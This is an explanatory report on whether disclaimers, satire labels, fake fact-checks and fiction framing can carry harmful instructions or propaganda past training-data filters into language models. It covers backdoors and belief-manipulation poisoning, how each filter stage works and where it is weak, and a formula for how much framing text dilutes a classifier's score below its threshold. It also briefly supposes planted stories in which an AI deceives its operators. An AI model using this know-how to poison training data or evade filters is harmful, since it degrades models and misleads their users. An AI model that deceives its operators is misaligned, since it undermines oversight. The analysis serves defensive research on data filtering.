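# Can Disclaimers Carry Harmful Text Past Training-Data Filters?

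## What an attacker would need to achieve

A large language model is a program trained to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer trains the model on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the public web. Most of the model's information about the world comes from this stage. Pretraining produces a base model, which will continue any text a user gives it. In post-training, the developer uses a much smaller set of example answers and ratings to turn the base model into an assistant and train it to refuse harmful requests.

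Pretraining uses too much text for people to check it all first, so developers filter it with software. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) may need 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing budget. Quality filters keep text that resembles good writing, whatever its content. Safety filters remove text on dangerous or abusive subjects. Most leading labs do some basic safety filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), but it is often limited. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data from the language model's training text, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for later.

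If developers leave dangerous text in the training data and rely on post-training to make the model refuse, the model mostly keeps the knowledge, and anyone with a copy can retrain it to get that knowledge back. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data without text about dual-use biology, meaning biology that could serve either medicine or weapons. Those models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the subject, while existing post-training safeguards usually fail within several hundred, and the filtering did not harm their unrelated abilities. A filter that lets through enough dangerous documents would weaken that protection.

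Anyone can publish a web page, so anyone can try to place text in a future training set. Data poisoning means doing this to change what a model knows, believes or does. One form is the backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the prompt. For example, Anthropic worked with two British institutes to train models that wrote gibberish whenever a particular keyword appeared. Belief manipulation needs no trigger and shifts a model's answers on a subject for every user. One real attempt at data poisoning is Poison Fountain, a project covered by Futurism that aims to feed sabotaged text to AI companies' web crawlers.

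An attacker trying to poison a model's training data might use a disclaimer to get harmful text past the filters. Here, a disclaimer is any wording that tells readers not to believe, follow or take literally the rest of a document, such as a safety warning, a satire label or a note that the story is invented. The payload is the harmful instructions or false claims that the disclaimer accompanies. To succeed, the attacker would need the filter to score the document as responsible writing and keep it, and the model to learn the payload despite the disclaimer.

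### Three disguises

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly weak attacker with the powers of an ordinary web user, who can post and publish but has no access to the developer's data or code and does not know which pages a crawler will pick up. The attacker's only technical advantage is being able to run publicly released filters on the text before posting it. The attacker might want to use the model to reach its users, or to damage the model itself, for instance by making it comply with requests it should refuse.

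Dangerous instructions labelled as educational are easy to find on GitHub, the most widely used site for sharing software. In *Unveiling A Hidden Risk*, Masud and Faloutsos (2024) searched it for projects that described themselves as being for educational purposes only, and found 35,200. ChatGPT, which saw the projects' titles, descriptions and introductory files but not their code, classed 9,294 of them as malicious, including keyloggers and ransomware. That is about 26% of all the projects, the figure the paper gives, but about 42% of the 22,200 that had enough text to classify. The researchers checked 100 of the malicious labels by hand and found 85% of them correct.

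None of this shows that anyone is targeting a language model. An attacker targeting one would control a few code repositories or a personal site, and would want a future model to pass the instructions on to people who could not otherwise have found or followed them. The motive is a little odd, since whoever writes the instructions already has them. To succeed, the attacker would need the model to recall the procedure accurately when someone asks for it.

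Propagandists have a clearer motive and far more pages. The Pravda network, a Moscow-based group of about 150 websites, published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Pravda mostly republishes material with little disguise, but other Russian outlets present theirs as fact-checking. *Russia launches fact-checking website which conceals pro-Kremlin narratives* (Nilsson-Julien, 2025) describes the Global Fact-Checking Network, which began posting in April 2025 and counts the state news agency TASS among its founders. One of its articles called the seizure of homes in occupied Mariupol legal, and a line at the very bottom said the piece reflected the author's personal position. A predecessor, War on Fakes, did not name its authors, according to *Fake Russian fact-checkers spread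 propaganda about the war in Ukraine* (Anastasovska, 2023).

Satire labels offer similar cover. Claire Wardle, who co-founded the misinformation research group First Draft, told AFP that "bad actors" call their content satire knowing that people will probably share it without the label. They have an incentive to do so because, according to Meta's *How fact-checking works*, a post that fact-checkers rate as satire gets no warning label and no restriction. These tricks target human readers and platform moderators, and they may or may not work on a training filter.

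A warning or satire label marks the payload as something to reject, so the attacker needs the model to learn the payload despite the label. A fake fact-check can instead label someone else's true claim "false" and present the propaganda as the correction, so a model that accepted the label would learn what the propagandist wanted. In both cases, the attack is belief manipulation, and it succeeds if the assistant gives the propagandist's account of events to everyone who asks.

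Harmful conduct presented as fiction is the most speculative case, and documented attempts are hard to find. A plausible attacker would be an activist or prankster who publishes many stories on a story-sharing site in which, for example, an AI system deceives its operators and benefits from it. To succeed, the attacker would need to change how the model tends to behave. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small share of documents, from propensities such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. They suspect that filtering can suppress knowledge but has much less effect on propensities. Two earlier studies had found that models trained without toxic and harmful text were sometimes easier to attack than models trained with it, perhaps because a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour in order to avoid it. If that is right, a story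 about harmful conduct that gets past a filter matters less than instructions for causing harm that get past it.

### Most disclaimers are sincere

Deliberate disguises are a small part of the text that carries disclaimers. GitHub's *Active Malware or Exploits* recommends that people who post potentially harmful security research describe it in a disclaimer, so many of the labels that Masud and Faloutsos counted may follow that advice. The genuine International Fact-Checking Network, whose name the Russian outlet imitates, has 179 active member organisations, according to J-Wire's *The ‘fact check’ network waging a war on truth* (2025), and they repeat false claims in order to rebut them. Medical warnings, satirical magazines and crime novels are other legitimate examples. A filter that treated disclaimers as a sign of harmful text would remove or flag huge numbers of harmless documents (false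 positives), including much of the text from which a model could learn what is dangerous or untrue.

How much the author's honesty matters depends on the payload. If a security researcher and a criminal publish the same ransomware under the same label, a model would learn the same thing from both. If the developer wanted to exclude ransomware code, both documents are false negatives, meaning harmful documents that the filter kept, even though the researcher was not attacking anything. A real fact-check and a fake one, however, make different claims, so telling them apart requires knowing which claims are true, and a quality filter does not check that.

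### Four conditions

For any of these plans to work, four things have to happen:

1. A crawler collects the text, and the payload is still there after software has converted the page to plain text.
2. The developer's filters keep it.
3. The model learns the payload despite the disclaimer.
4. The effect survives post-training.

Graf and colleagues treat the route into the training set as a chain of this kind. They multiply the chance that an attacker can get text onto a page, the chance that the crawl captures it, and the chance that the filters then keep it. The product is the inclusion probability, the chance that text placed on the web ends up in a finished training set. The same logic extends to the end of the process:

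P(success) = P(collected) × P(kept) × P(learned) × P(survives)

Each step's probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. The attacker's overall chance is the product of the four probabilities, so it is zero if any of them is zero, and under 3% if each is 40%.

The formula is a bit too simple, because collection and filtering apply to individual documents, while learning and post-training affect the whole model. An attacker can make up for poor odds at collection and filtering by publishing more pages. More pages may also help with learning, but they may not help much with post-training.

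Evidence about one step can be mistaken for evidence about the next. For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab searched for propaganda in Common Crawl, a public web archive on which many developers train models. It then gave Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B the openings of known articles to see whether the model would complete them. The model reproduced almost word for word an article from the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which the archive had captured at least 17 times in 2023. Reliable Russian News had nearly 10,000 archived pages, but the lab could not get the model to reproduce any of its content. Meta may have filtered the site out, or the model may have trained on it without memorising it, or learned something vaguer than whole sentences. The test cannot distinguish a failure at step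 two from a failure at step three.

Laboratory studies, by contrast, leave out steps that an attacker would have to complete. In the gibberish experiment that Anthropic describes, the researchers put poisoned documents straight into the training data and measured the result on base models. This is good evidence that a model can learn from a few planted documents. The experiment did not test whether a crawler would find the documents, a filter would keep them, or post-training would undo their effect. The documents also carried no disclaimer.

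Post-training can remove most of a strong effect that planted text has on a base model. Graf and colleagues planted short texts that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, in the training data of small models. When planted text made up 0.1% of all tokens, their largest base model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favoured company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a model trained on clean data. Post-training on clean examples shrank this gap from 19 points to 2.6. With a hundredth as much planted text, the gap after post-training was 2.3 points, so the extra text made almost no difference to the final model. These models are tiny by current standards, and the planted text again had no disclaimer.

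Survival also means different things in the two cases. Propaganda has to show up in the assistant's ordinary answers, but dangerous instructions only have to remain somewhere in the model's parameters. This is enough because refusal training may hide the instructions without removing them, and someone with a copy of the model can then train the refusals away.

### Training and retrieval

A chatbot can also repeat a claim that was never in its training data. Many chatbots look up web pages while they answer (retrieval), and an attacker who controls one of those pages can influence the answer without passing any of the four steps. NIST distinguishes poisoning, which requires control over training data, from attacks on a deployed system, which can work through documents the model reads at run time.

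The two problems have different remedies. DFRLab points out that a developer can immediately block a bad website from the search tool. But removing what a model has already learned may require retraining it. A clean training set also doesn't protect a model from harmful text it retrieves. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, as search results would be.

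Reports on Russian propaganda often blur the distinction between training data and retrieved data. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's claims in 33% of answers. The headline of Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) attributes this to training, but the NewsGuard passage quoted in the article refers to "retrieved data".

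In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 prompts repeatedly to four chatbots with web search and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers cited Pravda sites, nearly all in reply to narrow questions that Pravda had covered and reputable outlets had not (a "data void"). The researchers argue that successful poisoning would have produced such citations across all kinds of questions. This is reasonable, but counting links reveals little about training because a link to a live page is a sign of retrieval.

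Later audits also test chatbots as people use them. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) describes the same mechanism in newer models. Where mainstream coverage is missing, the chatbot searches and uses what it finds on sites that do cover the topic. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) reports from a larger audit that leading chatbots repeat Kremlin propaganda much less often than earlier work suggested, and question it more than half the time when they do present it. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group of self-described poisoners with 46,000 followers. Their most colourful success was getting the claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary, but a search summary draws on pages that the system has just looked up. To find out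 what got into the training data, an auditor has to switch off the search tool or test a base model directly.

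## How training-data filters decide what to keep

Suppose someone publishes a page about growing a dangerous virus, with a notice at the top that the text is a warning and nobody should try this. Before the page can be used to train a model, it has to pass a series of filters that each measure something different. Most of them check web addresses, count words or compare documents with one another, so a disclaimer makes little difference to the result. A disclaimer is more likely to affect the classifiers near the end of the series. A classifier is a small model trained on labelled examples to score documents, and the developer keeps or removes each document according to its score.

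*Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes one such pipeline in unusual detail. The institute started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, and its final dataset, Dolma 3, draws on about 3.15 billion of them.

### Turning the page into text

Common Crawl's copy of a page includes menus, advertisements and layout code. Extraction software is meant to remove these and keep the article. It doesn't assess what the text means, but it can remove a disclaimer and keep the harmful text, for example when the disclaimer is a satire label in the site's banner or a warning that appears as an image.

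Pipelines differ in what they drop. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) ran poisoned text through the pipelines for three public training sets (FineWeb, C4 and DCLM), each of which extracts text differently. C4's pipeline also deletes every line that does not end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop, so it would delete an unpunctuated one-word label above a story and keep the story. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that FineWeb's pipeline leaves out this rule.

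When the disclaimer is removed this early, the later filters score the harmful text alone, so the disguise doesn't help the attacker. But if the text passes anyway, the attacker benefits, because the model trains on it with nothing to mark it as false or dangerous. Honest satire can also lose its disclaimer and enter the training data unmarked.

### Addresses, languages and word counts

The institute removed pages hosted on blocklisted spam and adult sites, checking only their addresses. It also used a language classifier to estimate the probability that each page was in English. FineWeb keeps pages that score at least 0.65, and Graf and colleagues used the same cut-off when they reproduced the Dolma 3 filters. Adding an English disclaimer to an English page does not affect the result of this language check.

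Simple rules then remove text that does not look like prose. Many pipelines use a set called the Gopher rules, named after a DeepMind language model. *DeGenTWeb* (2026) lists the Dolma version, in which a page fails if it has fewer than 50 words or more than 100,000, if under 80% of its words contain a letter, or if it has fewer than two of eight very common words such as "the" and "of". Almost any ordinary prose within those length limits passes, whatever its content.

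A disclaimer could lift a very short page over the Gopher rules' 50-word minimum, but otherwise it hardly affects whether a page passes. Planted text can have a similar effect. *Anti-AI in the Wild* found that poisoned documents from two attacks, TrojanPuzzle and SUDO, passed the rules more often than the clean versions. The planted content had made short documents longer or replaced brief refusals with fluent answers. The rules also remove some poisoned text, but only because it is badly formed. The requirement that most words contain a letter accounted for 97.2% of the removals of Poison Fountain text.

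Some pipelines also look for offensive words. C4's filter can drop a whole page because of a single word on its list. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German-first model for phones, removes a page only if profane words exceed a set share of the total, so an isolated swear word doesn't get a page removed. Adding a harmless disclaimer lowers that share, but it doesn't reduce the number of listed words, so it can't help a page pass a filter like C4's.

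In the *Olmo 3* pipeline, all these checks together removed 84.6% of the documents and left 38.8 billion.

### Duplicates

The institute next removed repeated text in three passes. Deleting exact copies left 12.8 billion documents, and deleting near-copies, such as an article that several sites carry under different headers, left 9.8 billion. The last pass deleted repeats of any string of at least 500 bytes (roughly 80 English words), keeping at least one copy.

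Most disclaimers are shorter than that. But if a network of sites put the same long notice on every page, this pass would delete the notice from nearly all the pages and leave the payloads. It would also remove repeated payloads. An attacker who posted the identical page a thousand times would get one copy into the collection, and a propaganda network that republishes the same articles on many sites would lose much of its apparent volume.

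### Quality classifiers

Unlike the rules above, a quality classifier responds to style, so a disclaimer could change its score.

One well-known filter produced FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb. Its makers had Meta's Llama 3 70B rate web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a much smaller model to predict the ratings. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a model that used the data, puts the number of ratings at 450,000. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that scoring all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb took 6,000 hours of computing on H100 chips. Keeping only pages that scored at least 3 removed about 92% of the text. Models trained on the remaining 1.3 trillion tokens did much better on tests of knowledge and reasoning, so developers have a strong reason to use filters like this.

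DCLM's classifier instead learned to separate ordinary web text from two collections of helpful answers: OpenHermes 2.5, which is largely AI-written responses to instructions, and ELI5, which comes from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Dolma 3's classifier uses both collections and adds two sets of chatbot conversations, UltraChat and WildChat.

In all three cases, the examples teach the classifier what helpful or explanatory writing looks like, not what is true or safe. A page that defines its terms and explains a procedure step by step resembles the good examples, even if the procedure is harmful. Adding a disclaimer in an educational tone makes the resemblance stronger. Chatbots tend to add cautions to their answers, so a classifier trained on chatbot conversations may associate a cautious tone with quality, though this is a guess.

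Dolma 3's classifier uses fastText, a simple method that needs very little compute and adds up evidence from individual words and short phrases. It takes almost no account of how sentences relate to one another, so it cannot connect a warning to the paragraph below it. The words of the warning count towards the page's score like any others.

A well-written payload may not need a disclaimer to pass a quality filter. O'Brien and colleagues took their web text from DCLM, which a quality classifier had already filtered, and a model trained on it still did far better than chance on questions about dangerous biology. Graf and colleagues found that, of the pages with planted comments that reached the Dolma 3 quality filter, nearly half passed. An educational disclaimer would help an attacker most if the payload was poorly written.

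Quality classifiers also differ in which sites they score highly. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compared the FineWeb-Edu classifier with one based on DCLM and found that the two shared only 368 of their top 1,000 web domains. It recommends combining classifiers to find more good documents. If a developer keeps every page that scores highly on either one, a disguised page has two chances to pass the filter.

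A high score can get a page repeated in the training data as well as kept. The institute sorted its web text into 24 topics, divided each topic into 20 quality bands, then discarded the worst pages and repeated the best. In the example that *Olmo 3* gives, the bottom 40% is removed and the model trains on the top 5% seven times. High-quality web pages also made up 22.5% of the data for midtraining, a shorter stage after pretraining in which developers use their best text. A disclaimer that pushed a page into the top band could therefore multiply the model's exposure to the payload.

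### A safety filter for dangerous biology

Of these stages, only the blocklist of adult sites and the list of offensive words screen for harmful content. A developer who wants to remove dangerous knowledge has to add a safety filter. O'Brien and colleagues built one for biology and published its design but withheld the filtered data. They measured its effect with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself.

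The filter has two steps. In the first, software searches every training document for 6,178 blocklisted technical terms. The researchers had a language model extract these terms from 15,231 papers on the target subject, and kept only those that were reasonably specific to the papers. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, more than 90% of the total, stayed in the training set without further checks.

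Documents with two or more terms went on to the second step, a ModernBERT classifier that the team had trained on 198,184 labelled documents. The filter split long documents into chunks and removed the whole document if any chunk scored above the threshold.

A warning on the virus page would not help it pass the blocklist, because adding text cannot reduce the number of listed terms and might add one by naming the hazard. The warning could help the page pass the classifier if the page is short enough for the warning and the payload to share a chunk, which can hold 8,192 tokens. In a longer document, a warning at the top does not affect the score of a later chunk that contains only the payload. Some classifiers score the whole document together instead. *DETER* (2026), which describes a way to suppress a model's medical knowledge, averages all the chunks of a document before scoring it, so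 harmless passages can dilute a harmful one.

The labelled examples may not adequately cover stories or safety warnings. Nearly all the expert-labelled documents were scientific papers, so the team had a language model rewrite some as lectures, exams and articles. It also added about 75,000 web pages labelled by a larger model, which was told to treat borderline cases as unsafe. The rewrites did not include stories or safety warnings, and the paper reports no tests of the classifier on either.

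The team then trained models on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One version used only the blocklist, removing every document that contained two or more of its terms. Another used only the blocklist for pretraining but both steps for midtraining. The biology scores in the table come from two forms of the test, one that shows the model the four possible answers and one that does not. Random guessing would score 25% on either.

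| Filter | Pretraining documents removed | Midtraining documents removed | Biology test, answers shown | Biology test, answers hidden | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist only | 8.42% | 9.36% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, plus classifier in midtraining | 8.42% | 4.96% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Filtering brought the models down to about chance when the answer options were hidden, but removed only part of their lead over chance when the options were shown. Some of the remaining lead may come from good guessing, even though the researchers had already removed 405 questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The model filtered with the classifier did slightly better than the unfiltered model on the general tests, perhaps because the team replaced the removed documents with scientific text that the classifier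 had approved.

### How often the filter was wrong

Two measures describe a filter's errors:

Recall = harmful documents flagged ÷ all harmful documents

Precision = harmful documents flagged ÷ all documents flagged

The blocklist had a recall of about 98%, so it missed about 2 in every 100 target documents. Its precision was 44% to 58%, depending on the test set, so roughly half of what it flagged was harmless.

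These figures do not apply directly to the web. More than a third of the test documents were on the target subject, far more than in a normal crawl, and the rest included many biology papers and pages that the blocklist had already flagged. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure errors on the actual training data because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. They did look at random samples of what the two-step filter removed, which included a report on oil prices during the Covid pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a cancelled basketball tournament and a programming question about protecting software from copying. They accept that the false positive rate is probably high.

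It also argues that recall must be high enough, since the filtered models scored close to chance. This is fair evidence that the filter removes most ordinary text on the subject, but weaker evidence that it removes disguised text, because people who wrote ordinary papers and web pages were not trying to get past a filter.

### What filtering protects against

The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of papers on the target subject. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this is not a huge amount, and that someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more. They think finding good text to train on would be harder, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

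Retraining on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid Circuit Breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing when a dangerous subject comes up.

To test how models use dangerous information in the prompt, the team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding Circuit Breaking to a filtered model largely stopped it from using the abstract to answer, but no combination of defences worked when the attacker both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

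### Anthropic's experiment

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tested similar filtering at Anthropic for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared several ways of scoring documents. The one that took the least compute measured how densely a page mentioned hazardous substances and other listed names. Methods that took more compute included giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet written rules and asking it to flag pages that broke them.

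The researchers had no labelled documents, so they generated test documents by having models answer harmless science questions and harmful weapons questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on these, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall in which 1 is perfect) of 0.96. A much smaller model, trained on labelled examples, scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so the researchers used the smaller model.

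When the team added Sonnet as a second step, the filter stopped working. A model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on weapons questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that real web pages differ too much from the generated documents they used for testing. If so, good results on generated documents are a poor guide to how a filter will handle ordinary web pages, and probably a worse guide to how it will handle pages that someone has disguised.

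The smaller model worked better alone. Removing every document that scored above 0.939 cut the trained model's accuracy on weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's lead over guessing, with no significant loss on other tests. The researchers also read samples of the flagged documents and found the kind of text they wanted to remove. This checks for false positives but does not show how many harmful documents the filter missed.

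### What developers disclose

Outsiders know little about the filters behind most leading models. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers have mentioned filtering harmful text from pretraining data, but that none had explained precisely what they removed, how they removed it, how much they removed or how they judged the result.

OpenAI released an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) in August 2025, and its document for that model is typical. In a passage quoted by Fortune (2025), the company says it filtered harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind the biology filter, told Fortune that companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining, partly because of competition and copyright. Chen and colleagues give more detail, but they describe an experiment and do not say whether any released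 Claude model uses the filter.

The November 2026 *Beam Model Technical Report*, from the company Reflection, describes only general safety cleaning of the training text. Its main safety figures are that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. These rates do not show whether disguised harmful text got into the pretraining data.

*Olmo 3* is far more open, and the Allen Institute even publishes its quality classifier, which helps both researchers and attackers. The institute's web pipeline has no stage that filters out dangerous knowledge, so a page on growing viruses would only need to look like good writing to be kept.

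### Choosing the threshold

A safety classifier scores each document, and the developer removes those that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold removes more harmful documents but also more of the useful ones. A quality classifier gives better documents higher scores, so the developer removes those that score below the threshold, and lowering it keeps more documents. For example, lowering FineWeb-Edu's minimum score from 3 to 2 increases the dataset from 1.3 trillion tokens to 5.4 trillion, according to *GneissWeb*.

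*DETER* shows how avoiding false positives can make a classifier miss many target documents. Its method trains the model against every document the classifier selects, so selecting the wrong ones could damage the model's general knowledge. The researchers therefore chose a strict threshold, with a precision of 94% and a recall of only 51%. Out of 100 medical documents, the classifier would catch 51 and miss 49, while wrongly selecting about 3 others. The biology blocklist favors recall over precision. At its lower measured precision, it would catch 98 out of 100 target documents and wrongly flag about 125 others.

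O'Brien and colleagues set their classifier's threshold at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the filter kept a document only if the classifier was almost certain it was safe. This removed 4.96% of the midtraining documents, compared with 2.02% at a threshold of 0.5.

A low threshold also makes disclaimers less effective at getting text past the filter. Suppose the virus page would score 0.6 without its warning and 0.4 with it. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would keep the page only if it had the warning, while one with a threshold of 0.0105 would remove it either way. To get past the lower threshold, a disclaimer would have to bring the page's score close to zero.

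This caution did little harm in biology, where even the blocklist alone lowered the average score on general tests by only about half a point. But the loss depends on how much useful text resembles the harmful text. Chen and colleagues found that overly aggressive filtering mainly hurt performance on ordinary chemistry and biology. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tries to reduce such losses by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents.

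The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says filtering seems to work better against broad areas of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. Propaganda is even harder to filter, because false claims about a war cover the same places and events as honest reporting. A developer could remove nearly all pages on dangerous virology and still have a useful model, but removing nearly all pages about the war in Ukraine would also remove the news reports and fact-checks that contradict the propaganda.

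## Testing whether a disclaimer changes a filter's verdict

In the last example, a warning lowered the virus page's harm score from 0.6 to 0.4. A disclaimer could do this in three ways. Its harmless words could dilute a score that covers the whole document. It could make the page fit the written rules of some safety filters, which exempt educational, journalistic or fictional text. Or a language model rating the page could treat the disclaimer's description of the page as accurate.

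A developer needs to know which of these is happening because each has a different remedy. For example, scoring each passage separately stops dilution but doesn't help if the rules exempt too much.

### Dilution

Suppose a page contains a 300-word harmful passage and 300 words of framing. On a scale from 0 to 1, the passage averages 0.8 for harm and the framing averages 0.1. A classifier that averages over the whole page gives it a score of:

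(300 × 0.8 + 300 × 0.1) ÷ 600 = 0.45

A filter that removes pages scoring above 0.5 would keep this page. It would remove the page if it scored the two passages separately and used the higher score, because the harmful passage scores 0.8 no matter how much framing surrounds it.

Rearranging the sum gives the amount of framing that would bring a page down to the threshold:

Framing words = harmful words × (harmful score − threshold) ÷ (threshold − framing score)

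In this example, that is 300 × 0.3 ÷ 0.4, or 225 words. A threshold of 0.2 would require 1,800 words, and at a threshold of 0.1 or lower no amount would be enough. A ten-word label would lower the score only from 0.8 to about 0.78. So if a one-line satire notice changes the verdict on a long page that scored well above the threshold, dilution is probably not the reason.

Simple classifiers such as fastText roughly average over the words in a text. Larger ones process words in context and may not average, so only a test can show how much dilution affects them.

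Spammers were exploiting dilution more than twenty years ago. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek trained two common kinds of filter on 500,000 Hotmail messages that users had labelled. Both filters gave each word a weight, positive if typical of spam and negative if typical of legitimate email, and blocked messages whose total was too high. An attacker who could only guess which words looked legitimate got half of the blocked spam through by adding 150 words or fewer. An attacker who could send test messages needed about 30 words. Adding random dictionary words backfired because so much spam already contained them that the filters had learned to treat them as a sign of spam.

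One attack based on test messages cut the amount of spam blocked by 63% for one filter and by nearly 100% for the other. After Lowd and Meek retrained the filters on examples of the padded spam, both blocked about as much as they had before the attack. A developer of training-data filters could retrain on disguised documents in the same way, but would have more trouble finding them, because nobody sees most of the documents in a training set, whereas email users complain about the spam they receive.

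Hate-speech detectors had the same weakness. In *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues tested seven detectors on hateful posts padded with 10 to 50 common English words. One detector's F1 score on hate speech fell from 0.70 to 0.27, and another's from 0.75 to 0.48. Including padded posts in the training data raised both scores to 0.68.

A third detector hardly changed. Most of its non-hateful training examples were offensive tweets, so adding ordinary words to a hateful post did not make it look more like them. A disclaimer's effect probably also depends on the training examples. If safety notices were common in a classifier's harmless training documents and rare in its harmful ones, the classifier may treat a safety notice as strong evidence that a page is harmless.

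Gröndahl and colleagues also point out that adding hateful text to an ordinary post makes it hateful, but adding ordinary text to a hateful post may not make it ordinary. A filter that scores a page by its worst passage accounts for this difference, unlike one that averages across passages. But it also loses the context that makes an honest page harmless. If a fact-check quotes a false claim in one passage and rebuts it in the next, the filter scores the quotation without the rebuttal.

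### Use and mention

Philosophers of language distinguish between using words and mentioning them. Someone who shouts a slur at a stranger uses it, while someone who quotes the slur to condemn it only mentions it. The same distinction applies to claims. An anti-vaccine post that calls a vaccine "gene therapy" uses the claim, and a doctor who quotes the post to correct it mentions the claim. An attacker uses a false claim but disguises the text as a sincere fact-check, which would only mention it.

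Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether classifiers could distinguish using harmful language from mentioning it. They took pairs of texts from existing datasets, each with a hateful or false statement and a reply opposing it, known as counterspeech. They then asked language models to classify each text as using or mentioning the harmful language, and separately to judge whether it was hate speech or misinformation.

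GPT-4 made the fewest errors overall, but it still mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. When it made this mistake, it also wrongly flagged the reply as harmful 16% of the time, compared with under 5% when it didn't. Older classifiers were often worse. Perspective, a widely used moderation tool from Google, flagged 20% of the replies to hate speech as toxic, and a fake-news detector flagged 98% of the replies to misinformation.

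The errors suggest that the models relied on surface features. Replies about Covid vaccines were more likely to be false positives if they contained technical vocabulary about the vaccines, and less likely if they bluntly rejected the claim. False positives were also more common among replies that put the harmful words in quotation marks, even though quotation marks are the standard way to show that a writer is mentioning words rather than using them.

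The researchers then explained the distinction in GPT-4's prompt, gave it examples and told it to reason step by step. This greatly reduced the number of replies it flagged and cost little in missed harmful statements:

| Task and prompt | Counterspeech wrongly flagged | Harmful statements caught |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, ordinary prompt | 8.9% | 80.0% |
| Hate speech, distinction explained | 1.6% | 77.6% |
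| Misinformation, ordinary prompt | 10.2% | 92.0% |
| Misinformation, distinction explained | 4.2% | 89.6% |

This tradeoff looks excellent for the undisguised harmful statements in the test. The better prompt might have missed many more of them if their writers had imitated counterspeech. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge this risk and add that people can also use mentioned language to hide what they really mean.

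A filter might also detect disguised documents by measuring how much harmful text a page reproduces. In this dataset, the longest run of words that a reply shared with the statement it opposed averaged only about three and a half words. Sincere counterspeech repeated a phrase and then argued with it, while a disguised document has to include all the harmful text it is meant to get past the filter. This test would work less well on long fact-checks, which may quote whole paragraphs.

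The distinction between use and mention matters much less for instructions than for claims, because instructions, like the ransomware in the earlier example, teach a model the same thing whatever the author intends. A developer can therefore tell a filter to consider the author's attitude when judging claims but not when judging instructions.

### Rules that exempt text about harm

Developers who use language models to rate training text must define what counts as harmful, and they usually want to keep text that discusses harm responsibly. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) uses three labels to make this distinction. "Toxic" covers pages that promote harm or explain how to cause it, such as guides to financial fraud. "Topical" covers pages about harmful subjects, including news of violent events, academic work on conspiracy theories and tutorials on ethical hacking.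 Everything else is "safe". The developer removes the toxic pages and keeps the rest.

The Microsoft researchers wrote a prompt that had GPT-4o apply the scheme, and used it to label 3 million web pages. About 3.9% of the pages from FineWeb were toxic and 10.6% were topical. A filter that ignored context and removed everything about harmful subjects would discard almost three topical pages for every toxic one.

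To check the prompt, two experts labelled 491 pages. The prompt caught 79% of the toxic pages, and 87% of the pages it flagged were toxic. But it caught only 61% of the toxic pages in the hate and violence category and 57% in the ideological harm category, which includes disinformation and political radicalisation. Mendu and colleagues attribute the weak results for hate and violence to pages that report a hateful or violent incident without endorsing it, which is the form a propagandist would copy.

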